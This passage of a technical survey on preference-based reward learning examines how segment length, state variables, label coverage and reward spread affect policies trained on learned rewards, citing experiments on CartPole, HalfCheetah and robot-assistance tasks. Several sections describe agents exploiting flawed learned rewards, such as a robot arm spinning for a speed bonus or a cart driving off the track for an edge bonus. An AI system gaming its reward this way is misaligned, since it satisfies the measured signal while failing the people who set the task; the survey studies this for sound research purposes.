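But they found that dividing the episode into more segments hardly speeds up learning when the labeller reports each segment's total reward, with some noise, instead of a thumbs up or down. Segment length may therefore have mattered less for the exact-reward labels in Makarov's control experiment than for the pairwise choices, although Makarov didn't test this.

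*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) compares pairs of segments while keeping the number of labelled steps equal, and trains the policy without a reward model. The labeller judges each segment by its reward plus an estimate of what the current policy would earn afterwards. The regret model instead measures actions against the best possible policy.

They prove a bound on the error in estimating the value of a policy from such segments:

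error ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ · ν.

Here N is the number of steps the labeller watches per policy update, γ is the discount, ν is the largest error in the labeller's estimate of the future, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term grows with L because the same N steps give fewer segments. The second shrinks because a longer segment leaves less of the future to estimate. With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 1 step to 40 multiplies the first term by 6.3 but reduces the second by only about a third. Long segments are therefore worthwhile only if the labeller watches many steps or estimates the future badly.

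Assmus and colleagues tested segment lengths of 5, 20 and 50 steps on three simulated robots, with 100 runs for each setting. With the longest episodes, at least one of these lengths beat every method that compared whole episodes in all three tasks. This comparison favors the segment method, because someone choosing a length in advance might not pick the best of the three.

A larger test on one robot, HalfCheetah, compared segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5. It used 4,000 runs and six budgets of labelled steps, ranging from one-sixteenth to twice the main experiment's budget. The best length rose as the budget grew, as the bound suggests.

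Even the smallest of these budgets is far larger than those in the CartPole experiments. In the main experiment with 1,000-step episodes, the labeller watched 90,000 steps per policy update, or 9,000 pairs of 5-step segments. The synthetic labeller answered each pair 50 times, giving 450,000 answers per update. With 30 labels from a person, the number of labels is a much tighter limit than the number of steps, so the best length could be longer than these results suggest. None of these experiments varied the segment length in CartPole with so few labels.

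## State dimension, reward features and coverage

"Dimension" can refer to the size of the state, the reward, the reward model or the labelled data, and these can be very different. CartPole's state has only four variables, but that alone doesn't show that a few labels would be enough.

| Quantity | In CartPole |
|---|---|
| State variables | 4: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity |
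| Features that the reward depends on | 1, if the feature is whether the pole and cart are within their limits |
| Weights in the reward model | 4,545 for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units |
| States in the labelled segments | At most 2,500 for 50 comparisons of 25-step segments |

The number of weights depends much more on the network than on the task. If the reward model reads only the state, the same network has 5,377 weights for a robot with 17 state variables, 18% more than for CartPole. Xie and colleagues used about 134,000 weights for their cart-pole.

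The last row of the table concerns coverage, which is how much of the state space that a policy will visit appears in the labelled segments. It depends on both the number and the variety of states in those segments.

### Why four variables don't guarantee few labels

Suppose an experimenter gives the reward model a single feature, equal to 1 while the pole and cart are within their limits and 0 otherwise. The reward then has one weight, and the main thing to learn is that it is positive. About a dozen labels could be enough to show this, provided they aren't ties.

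A weighted sum of the four raw variables can't give an upright pole the highest reward, no matter how many labels it is trained on. A positive weight on the pole's angle gives a pole leaning right a higher reward than an upright one, and a negative weight does the same for a pole leaning left. The reward has to fall in both directions, so a linear model needs a feature such as the absolute value of the angle. A neural network can learn this feature from the raw angle, but only if the labels show that leaning either way is bad.

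In a small set of labels, most of the falls may be in the same direction. In the earlier example where 10% of segments contain a failure, 30 labels include about five that rank a segment with a fall below one without. If each fall is equally likely to go left or right, there is a 38% chance that at least four of the five go the same way. If four go right, a reward model fitted to these labels might give a pole leaning left a higher reward than an upright one.

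*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al.) describes a similar mistake that occurred even with 52,326 labels. In one task, a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon. Most of the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon backwards instead of bringing it close to the mouth. It gave its highest rewards for moving the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. The robot trained on this learned reward succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

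Poor coverage is a separate problem. The earlier division of each variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells. The 2,500 states in 50 comparisons could fill at most a quarter of them, and they fill far fewer in practice because consecutive states are similar. A 25-step segment lasts half a second, in which a cart moving at 1 unit per second travels 0.5 units, about the width of one position interval.

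But the reward model doesn't have to learn a separate reward for every cell. The failure reward doesn't depend on either velocity, which leaves 100 combinations of position and angle. A network also applies what it learns about one state to similar states. The 2,500 states could be plenty if they were well spread out.

Early in training, the labeled episodes almost never include the cart leaving the track. An untrained policy usually drops the pole after about 20 steps, and even 20 pushes in the same direction would move the cart only about 0.8 units, a third of the way to the limit. Collecting more labels from the same episodes wouldn't help, but using a better policy or starting some episodes with the cart near the edge would.

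The number of comparisons can also be a misleading measure of coverage because many comparisons can reuse the same few trajectories. The smallest dataset that Tien and colleagues used had 780 labels but only 40 trajectories, because they compared every trajectory with every other. An experimenter could get 780 labels in the same way from 40 CartPole episodes that all show the pole falling within a second.

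One remedy is to add behaviour that the policy can't produce yet. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare written descriptions of a robot arm's movements. In a button-pressing task, the model's answers matched the true reward only 58.2% of the time. Early pairs often showed two failed attempts of similar quality. Asking about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and discarding inconsistent answers raised agreement to 64.8%.

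The language model then wrote out an imagined movement that came closer to the goal, which was added to the training data as the better half of a new pair. Agreement rose to 72.3%, although the labeller itself was no better. The policy had improved, and its segments were probably easier to tell apart. A comparable step in CartPole would be to add a made-up segment of steady balancing to the first round of labels.

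### When extra variables hurt

The opposite argument is that more state variables always require more labels. The √(d/n) bound seems to support this, since every variable given to a linear reward model adds to d, even if the true reward doesn't depend on it.

A few extra labels can be enough to rule out variables unrelated to the task. Suppose we add 16 variables of random noise to CartPole and have five labels that each prefer one segment of a pair. Each noise variable has a 1 in 16 chance that its total is higher in the preferred segment all five times, or lower all five times. The chance that at least one of the 16 matches the labels perfectly is 64%. With ten such labels, it drops to 3%.

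Each extra ranking halves the chance that a given noise variable matches all the labels, so one more ranking offsets doubling the number of noise variables. This estimate counts only perfect matches with a single variable. A network can also fit the labels by combining several noise variables, so offsetting the doubling probably takes more than one extra ranking.

Variables that correlate with the reward in the labelled data cause more trouble than those that don't, because more labels from the same kind of behaviour repeat the correlation. The general term for relying on such a variable is *causal confusion*, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning.

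Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features misled a reward model in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received eight irrelevant numbers, including the angular velocities of the joints. In the labelled trajectories, faster rotation happened to correlate with slightly higher reward, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. It predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the agent trained on it folded its arm and spun.

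Removing all the irrelevant variables greatly improved the agent's performance. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant variables left in.

The table below gives the true return, averaged over three runs, for Reacher and two other tasks with different numbers of labels.

| Task | 780 labels | 7,140 labels | 52,326 labels | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
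| Reacher | −13.3 | −11.9 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 179 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,627 | 2,968 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 state variables, but its reward is almost entirely its forward velocity, which is one of the inputs. With 7,140 labels, the agent's return was 86% of that of an agent trained on the true reward. The return was lower with 52,326 labels, but the reward model trained on them still gave the better policy a higher score, so the failure was probably in the policy training.

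Lunar Lander had only nine inputs, one of them irrelevant, yet the learned reward failed at every number of labels tested. The task's true reward is mostly the change in a score since the previous step. The listed inputs describe a single step, so the reward model had to infer the change. In these tasks, the form of the reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of inputs.

Adding a variable can even make a reward easier to learn. In another task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, moved far enough from its last point of contact and didn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs were enough to determine whether a scratch counted, but neither more labels nor a larger network helped it learn the rule. When Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched, performance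 improved sharply.

Removing a variable can also do harm. In the feeding task, when the state of the food was hidden from both the reward model and the policy, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the food was visible. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing variables were essential for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

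In CartPole, the failure reward does not depend on the two velocities, so they are the variables closest to being irrelevant. A pole about to fall is usually rotating outwards, so a reward model may learn to penalise fast rotation. This could help the agent react earlier, but it could also discourage the quick movements that save a leaning pole. None of the CartPole experiments tested these effects by hiding the velocities from the reward model.

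### Giving the reward model less to learn

A linear reward can work even when the state is large, if someone supplies good features. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this in tasks with up to 312 state variables. Their method, EARS, uses a language model to propose a small set of features, written as short functions in code. A labeller then compares pairs of imagined trajectories, each a list of feature totals drawn at random from a plausible range. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. The labeller's choices determine the weight of each feature in the reward.

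This removes much of the coverage problem, because the experimenter can ask about combinations that no policy has produced. In CartPole, a labeler could compare "pole upright for 20 steps, cart near the edge" with "pole leaning for 20 steps, cart in the middle" before any agent is trained.

They tested the features in a simulated task of giving insulin to a diabetes patient, which has 96 state variables. After 2,000 labels, they ranked 500 real trajectories by the learned reward and by the true reward, then scored how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For two versions of the true reward, the scores were 0.74 and 0.71 with the proposed features, compared with 0.44 and 0.07 with the raw state variables as features.

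The gap may have causes other than the number of variables. Both versions of the true reward are non-linear in blood glucose, so a weighted sum of raw variables can't reproduce them. The rule for choosing pairs also tended to pick pairs that differed in irrelevant variables, where the candidate rewards disagreed most.

The scores may also be too optimistic, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on the same 500 trajectories they had used to fit a substitute for the true reward. They needed the substitute because the true reward can't score an imagined trajectory directly. They didn't train a policy on the learned reward, so the scores show only how well it ranked existing behaviour.

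Another approach is to learn a representation of the state from unlabelled behaviour. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used every step the agent took to train a network to predict an encoded version of the next state from the current state and action. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of this representation. They used the preference labels to train both the layer and the representation.

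They added this to PEBBLE and tested two versions that score the predictions differently. In the table, a score of 1 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward, and each score is an average over the whole of training and ten runs.

| Task | State variables | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels | Dynamics-aware, 50 labels | Dynamics-aware, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 17 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.70 | 0.88 and 0.94 |
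| Walker-walk | 24 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.66 and 0.62 | 0.86 and 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 78 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.65 and 0.31 | 1.10 and 1.10 |

According to the abstract, 50 labels with this method match 500 labels with existing approaches. The average scores support this only for one version on quadruped-walk, which scored 0.65 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. On walker-walk and cheetah-run, both versions averaged less with 50 labels than PEBBLE did with 500, though the gaps are no larger than the standard deviation of the dynamics-aware runs. When both use 50 labels, the method still scores much higher than PEBBLE in most cases. But one version failed completely on two robot-arm tasks because its representation collapsed.

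PEBBLE's scores also show why it is hard to judge the effect of state dimension by comparing different tasks. It did best on the task with the most state variables when it had 50 labels, but worst on that task when it had 500. Someone who tested only one of these budgets could conclude that more state variables help or that they hurt, depending on the budget.

It is unclear how much a learned representation would help in CartPole. The four variables already describe the state completely, so there is little to compress. A learned representation might still make it easier to recognise that a pole leaning and rotating outwards will soon fall.

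A third option is to keep the network but restrict how its weights can change. Zhou and Biyik (2026) do this with PreferenceEKF in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They first train a network with two 64-unit layers on eight labels for 420 steps, then use 200 of the weight settings from during training to calculate 200 directions of weight movement. Later labels can change the weights only along these directions. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm often used to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the weight estimate and its uncertainty.

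The tests of PreferenceEKF used 60 further labels on 50-step segments, in 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of stored trajectories from simulated robots, robot hands and mazes. The synthetic labeller made mistakes in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices significantly better than an ensemble of five networks. It did about as well as a method that samples many possible settings of the last layer, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. Choosing pairs by their expected information was not significantly better than choosing them at random (p = 0.077), as in Clarke's CartPole experiments.

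Sixty-eight labels carry at most 68 bits, far too few to determine 200 numbers, let alone several thousand weights. The reward model could still predict choices well, because many settings of the weights rank segments in nearly the same way and the method starts with an assumption about which settings are likely.

However, Tien and colleagues found that increasing the network's size seemed to make performance worse with 780 labels. Even with 52,326 labels, only the feeding task improved steadily as network size increased.

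PreferenceEKF's better predictions did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik found that all the methods produced policies with similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. They trained these policies only on the stored trajectories, with an algorithm that avoids relying on actions missing from the data. They didn't test CartPole, where the agent can move into states that no label covers during the usual training loop, and rewards are harder to predict there.

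### Why CartPole and Pendulum can't settle it

The agent observes three numbers in Pendulum (the sine and cosine of the angle, and the angular velocity) and four in CartPole. Makarov's agents did fairly well on Pendulum with 50 comparisons but needed several hundred to do well on CartPole, which might look like an effect of dimension.

But the two tasks differ in ways that probably matter more. Pendulum's reward changes at every step with the angle, the speed and the force used, so two segments almost never tie, whereas ties are common in CartPole. Pendulum episodes also start at a random angle anywhere in the full circle, so even an untrained policy produces varied segments, while CartPole episodes all start in nearly the same state. The actions, episode lengths and scoring scales also differ.

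A clean test would keep the task the same and change only what the reward model sees. It could use CartPole with fixed-length episodes and give different reward models the following inputs:

- the four original variables;
- the size of the pole's angle and the size of the cart's distance from the centre, ignoring their signs;
- the four variables plus 16 of random noise;
- 20 different mixtures of the four variables, so that there are more inputs but no new information;
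- the four variables plus one that predicts failure in the early episodes but not in later ones.

The policy would always receive the original four variables, to keep the difficulty of training it constant. Every reward model would learn from the same segments and labels, with label budgets from about 10 to 1,000. If each model instead collected its own labels during training, a better model would soon lead to better segments, and its advantage could come from coverage rather than from its inputs.

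The experimenter could measure coverage separately by keeping the inputs and the number of labels fixed and drawing the segments from 10, 40 or 160 episodes. Half of these sets could come only from untrained policies, and half from policies of every skill level. With at least 20 runs per condition and a random-reward baseline, the results would show how many extra labels each kind of dimension requires. The closest existing test is by Tien and colleagues, who removed irrelevant variables in Reacher but never used fewer than 780 labels.

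## From a fitted reward to a trained policy

Two reward models with the same held-out accuracy can produce very different policies. Held-out accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks segments, but training a policy also depends on the size of the rewards, and the policy can reach states that none of the test pairs contain.

### Three rewards with the same accuracy

Suppose an experimenter labels 10-step CartPole segments from early in training, when the cart never gets far from the middle of the track. In the safe segments, the pole stays within 3° of vertical. In the failing ones, it tilts steadily from 3° to 12°. Here are three rewards that could fit the labels:

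- The failure reward is −1 on the step where the pole or cart leaves its limits and 0 otherwise.
- The angle reward falls evenly from 0 for a vertical pole to −1 for a pole at 12° or beyond.
- The edge-bonus reward is the angle reward plus 1 whenever the cart is more than 1.5 units from the centre. No labelled segment goes there, so the labels can't correct the mistake.

All three rank every failing segment below every safe one, so each is 100% accurate on such pairs. Under the angle reward, for example, a failing segment has a return of about −6 and a safe one has at least −2.5.

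The table shows the total reward that three policies would earn over fixed-length episodes of 500 steps. The last policy drives the cart outwards at 1 unit per second, so the cart passes 1.5 units after 75 steps and leaves the track after 120.

| Policy | True return | Failure reward | Angle reward | Edge-bonus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the pole at step 20 | 20 | −1 | About −490 | About −490 |
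| Balances in the middle | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balances while driving off the track | 120 | −1 | 0 | 425 |

The failure reward ranks the best policy highest, but it does little to help an agent find it. Without discounting, failing at step 20 and failing at step 400 both earn −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, they earn −0.83 and −0.02, so failing later is better, but an agent that already lasts 400 steps can gain only another 0.02.

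Under the angle reward, a pole at 6° lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 on every step, so the agent gets feedback long before the pole falls. It should learn to balance quickly, but like the earlier reward that scored only tilt, this one gives it no incentive to stay on the track.

Training on the edge-bonus reward looks the same at first, because a policy that keeps dropping the pole never gets near the edge. Once the agent can balance, it sometimes drifts past 1.5 units, receives the bonus and learns to drive there. The true return then falls while the learned return keeps rising.

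### High accuracy and failed policies in experiments

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports three robot tasks that resemble the edge-bonus case. Each reward model learned from 52,326 labels. The table compares the policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned return: learned-reward policy | Learned return: true-reward policy | Success: learned-reward policy | Success: true-reward policy |
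|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 | 124 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher return, so the error was in the reward, not the policy training.

Small differences in validation accuracy did not predict the agent's behaviour either. In tests with imperfect labellers, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for behaviour unlike that in the labelled data, but performance got even worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

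*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees a policy close to the best one. But a reward model with a low error can still produce a poor policy, mainly because training moves the policy away from the states on which the experimenter measured the error.

A learned reward with wrong values can still produce a good policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards in small grid worlds directly to the true reward. One learned reward closely matched the true reward on its training data but differed from it when a second goal was added. The policy trained on that learned reward was still good. The paper also describes a variant with an object that destroys the goal, where the learned reward would lead the agent to that object and the true return would be zero.

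### Why the spread of rewards matters

A policy-gradient algorithm, such as PPO, makes an action more likely when it earns more than the agent's average. In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two behaviours, and a single number z sets the probability of the first at p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the two behaviours earn R₁ and R₂ on average, the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is

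p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

If both earn nearly the same, the slope is close to zero and the agent hardly changes, however high the two rewards are.

The agent also has to estimate this slope from episodes whose returns vary for other reasons, such as starting positions, random actions and errors in the reward model. Let d be the real difference between the two behaviours and s the standard deviation of this other variation. After n tries of each behaviour, the standard error of the estimated difference is s√(2/n). Reducing it to half of d takes

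n = 8s²/d²

tries of each. That is 8 tries if d equals s, but 800 if d is a tenth of s.

Noisy estimates are a problem even without a learned reward. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025) changed the policy only when they were confident that its performance would improve. On eight simulated control tasks, this made training up to 1.5 times faster and reduced the variance of returns by a factor of up to 1.75.

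Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a low spread of rewards limits how fast a policy can improve. They wrote the theorem for language models. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the training time needed to raise the average reward by g is at least

(1 − exp(−g/9)) / (8L²J²) × 1 / V^(1/3).

V is the variance of the learned reward over the starting policy's outputs, averaged over the prompts. L is the maximum length of an output, and J is the greatest sensitivity of the network's scores to its weights during training. The theorem has three main conditions:

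- The policy builds its output one choice at a time, using the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities.
- All rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, so "time" corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by their size.

The limit applies to improvement in both the true reward and the learned one. But low variance may do less harm if J grows a lot during training.

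Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves a reward model's accuracy unchanged but divides V by a million, which makes the minimum time 100 times longer. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair. The inaccurate model trains the policy faster because it scores one good output far above all the others. The proof assumes a simpler policy with a separate adjustable score for every output.

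In language-model experiments, training with a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance led to slower improvement than training with less accurate models. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, when the true reward could level off or fall under an inaccurate model.

Razin and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to any reinforcement learning task with a softmax policy. CartPole with PPO fits this description. The policy chooses between two pushes at each step, and the physics has no randomness, so the starting state and the sequence of pushes determine the episode. With the failure reward, the problem appears when every episode in a batch fails, because all the undiscounted returns are then −1 and the agent can't tell which attempts were better.

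However, the theorem's minimum training time is too small to help predict how long training in CartPole will take. With L = 500, the factor 8L² is two million, so for g = 0.5, J = 1 and V = 0.01, the minimum time is about 0.0000001, far less than one training step at usual step sizes. The theorem also doesn't cover DQN, which doesn't follow a policy gradient, or the usual policies for Pendulum, whose actions are continuous.

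*SLOPE* (2026) plots the predictions of three reward models in control tasks where rewards are rare, using the same states for each model and only states whose true reward is zero. The predictions of TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, are almost flat. They are nearly correct, but a planner can't use them to tell which states are closer to success. The paper's own method produces more varied predictions, which are less accurate as rewards but more useful as guidance.

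### What normalising the reward does

Experimenters often normalise a learned reward by subtracting its average m and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

normalised reward = (reward − m) / σ.

Normalisation restores the scale of the rewards, but it can't make a weak signal clearer, because it multiplies useful differences and errors by the same amount. Suppose a reward model scores upright poles 0.01 higher than leaning ones, while its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. After normalisation, the difference is about 0.1 and the standard deviation of the errors is about 1. The ratio d/s is the same, so the agent needs as many tries as before. Razin and colleagues also warn about this, and in their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the trends.

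Subtracting the average also sets the reward's constant arbitrarily, and the constant changes as the policy improves. For example, a reward model might output 1 for an upright pole and 0 for a leaning one. If the pole is upright on 40% of steps, the normalised rewards are +1.22 and −0.82. If it is upright on 99% of steps, they are +0.10 and −9.95, even with no new labels.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) says that normalisation doesn't change the optimal policy, which is true for fixed-length episodes but can be false in CartPole when episodes can end early. Suppose the pole is leaning, and the agent can either save it after five more leaning steps or let it fall after two. With a discount of 0.99 and the first pair of rewards, saving the pole and balancing it forever is worth about +112, while letting it fall is worth −1.6. With the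 second pair, saving it is worth −39 and letting it fall −20, so the agent does better by letting it fall. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average avoids this reversal.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

In the usual training loop, the policy and the reward model are trained together. If the policy starts to exploit a mistake in the reward, its next segments will show that behaviour, and new labels can correct the mistake. The final policy's success may therefore result from a series of earlier rewards. McKinney and colleagues tested the last reward on its own by freezing it and training a new policy from scratch.

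Their main test used HalfCheetah, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments. They varied how long the original policy trained while the labels came in, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. At each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

With the same number of labels, longer training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, most segments showed good running. The segments from a 1-million-step run covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new policy that couldn't run yet. They didn't test this by changing the segments directly.

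The theory of reward spread suggests how this could happen. A reward can be higher for slightly better running than for good running, yet nearly the same for all the clumsy movements of an untrained robot. Razin and colleagues prove that training with the same reward model can be fast from one starting policy and arbitrarily slow from another.

Something similar can happen when people adapt an existing reward with a few new labels. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found that the updated reward model overfitted to the new preferences, and the robot could no longer do its original task. To prevent this, they keep the original reward model and add a small number of new weights to represent the change.

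McKinney and colleagues also tested a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inside room, using 2,500 comparisons and 20 random seeds. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging made little difference to the original policies.

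The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the labels contained little information about the outside room. A single network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. If the errors over about 200 outside cells are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the largest will typically be about 14, above the true maximum reward of 10. Averaging five independent networks reduces the largest error to about 6. Averaging helps less if all five networks make the same mistake, which is likely when the labels are misleading.

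Longer training did not noticeably hurt new policies in a simpler 10 × 10 grid, so the HalfCheetah result isn't universal. Later results are also mixed, though they come from different experiments. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used comparisons to correct flawed rewards written by people. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. Longer training improved the pandemic policy but made the glucose policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during reward learning.

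*MAPL* (2026) fitted reward models for simulated walking robots to 500 trajectory pairs each, then trained five policies with different random seeds on each reward. These policies did at least as well as those trained on carefully tuned rewards on every terrain, and better on some. So a few hundred comparisons can produce a reward that works for new policies, at least with this method.

In CartPole, Clarke's basic protocol trained a new policy in every round, so its result with about 30 labels is better evidence of a reusable reward than a good score from a policy trained continuously alongside the reward model.

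### Locating a failure

When a policy trained on a learned reward performs badly, the cause could be the reward, the policy training or the task setup. In a task with a known true reward, an experimenter can separate them as follows:

1. Train policies on the true reward. If they fail as well, fix the policy training before judging the learned reward.
2. Train policies on the random-reward baseline. If they do as well as the policies trained on the learned reward, there is no evidence that the labels helped.
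3. Freeze the learned reward and train new policies on it. If they fail but the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded, the reward doesn't work from scratch.
4. Use the learned reward to score the policies from steps 1 and 3.
5. Measure held-out accuracy and the correlation between learned and true rewards, both on the original segments and on states that the final policies visit.

The first three steps should use the same settings, number of training steps and set of random seeds.

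Step 4 separates the three CartPole rewards from the start of this section, even though their accuracy is the same:

| Learned reward | Score for balancing in the middle | Score for driving off the track | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure reward | 0 | −1 | Training hasn't found the better policy | Longer training or a reward with more spread |
| Angle reward | 0 | 0 | The reward ignores the cart's position | Labels on segments where the cart leaves the track |
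| Edge-bonus reward | 0 | 425 | The reward is wrong near the edge | Labels on segments from the final policy |

The edge-bonus reward ranks all the original pairs correctly, but step 5 shows that it prefers a segment with the cart off the track to one with the cart in the middle. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two rewards that ignores differences in scale. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from clean labels, but further from it on the states the policies visited.

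In CartPole, the correlation with the true reward is undefined if the final policy balances for all 500 steps, because the true reward is then +1 in every state. Adding states from worse policies solves this, as long as the experimenter also reports the results for each policy separately.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Pearson Distance Correlation, which also checks whether a reward model has learned how large the differences in reward are. It correlates, across pairs of items, the absolute difference in true reward with the absolute difference in learned reward. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about the sizes of the differences. The measure ignores signs, so a model that reverses every preference can also score 1, which makes the measure useful only alongside accuracy.

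## What makes a learned reward useful with few labels

Forty-eight comparison labels carry at most 76 bits, even if the labeller can call two segments equal. A reward network has thousands of weights, so methods that work with this few labels need information from elsewhere. Some first train the reward model on other tasks or unlabelled behaviour. Others choose the pairs more carefully or ask the labeller for more than a single choice.

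### Learning from related tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train the reward model on older tasks first, so that it needs new labels only to learn what is different about the new task. For example, the rewards for opening a window and opening a door have a lot in common, since in both tasks a robot arm has to reach a handle and move it.

They use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. Let ψ be the starting weights, Dᵢ the labels for old task i, and L the loss. One training step of size α on task i changes the weights to

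ψᵢ = ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ),

where ∇L is the slope of the loss. MAML chooses ψ to make the sum of L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ) over the old tasks as small as possible. The starting weights don't need to suit any task well, as long as one step on a task's labels improves them a lot.

Hejna and Sadigh tested this on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, by pre-training a reward model on ten tasks and using it on six new ones. A synthetic labeller supplied 200 labels for closing a window and 2,500 for the hardest task, sweeping an object into a hole. These were a twentieth of the labels PEBBLE had used. The pre-trained reward model did about as well as PEBBLE with its full number of labels, while PEBBLE with the reduced number learned nothing useful.

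The saving counts only the labels for the new task. Pre-training used 1.5 million more, with 6,000 for each of 25 variations of each old task. A program generated these from known rewards, so labeling took no human time, but someone had to write those rewards and supply policies that could already do the old tasks. An experimenter who has no old tasks can't use this method.

Resetting the reward model to its pre-trained weights after each batch of new labels, then refitting it to all the new labels, worked better than continuing to train it from its current weights. Clarke also found that resetting the model helped in CartPole, although those resets used random weights.

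Pre-training can make the reward model less useful if the old tasks favor behavior that doesn't suit the new one. When a person supplied 100 labels for closing a door, PEBBLE made some progress because the robot could slam its arm into the door. The pre-trained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the old ones, but they didn't test this.

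Nobody has tried the method on CartPole with a few dozen labels. The old tasks could be balancing the pole at different points along the track, so the new labels would mainly need to show where the cart should be. Starting weights learned from those tasks would be a poor choice for a new task in which the pole should hang still.

### Treating random behaviour as bad

A random policy is usually bad at its task, and nobody needs to label its behaviour to know that. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP):

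1. Record 50,000 steps of a random policy.
2. Give every step the lowest possible reward, which is zero in their walking and swing-up tasks. These made-up labels are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train the reward model to predict them.
4. Put the same steps in the policy's memory and train the policy briefly, so that its behaviour changes.
5. Start collecting comparison labels on the new behaviour.

The fourth step keeps the labeller from spending the first comparisons on more random behaviour. Leaving out either the pre-training or the policy update made the results worse.

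The table shows the final return out of a maximum of 1,000, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. A synthetic labeller compared 50-step segments.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 534 ± 58 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 490 ± 50 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 705 ± 102 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 ± 229 | 753 ± 105 |

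The difference in Cheetah-run was not statistically significant. Muslimani and Taylor gave PEBBLE the same random data, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gap. They also tried pre-training the reward model to output zero on random numbers instead of real behaviour. This worked significantly worse, so the model did seem to learn what bad behaviour looks like.

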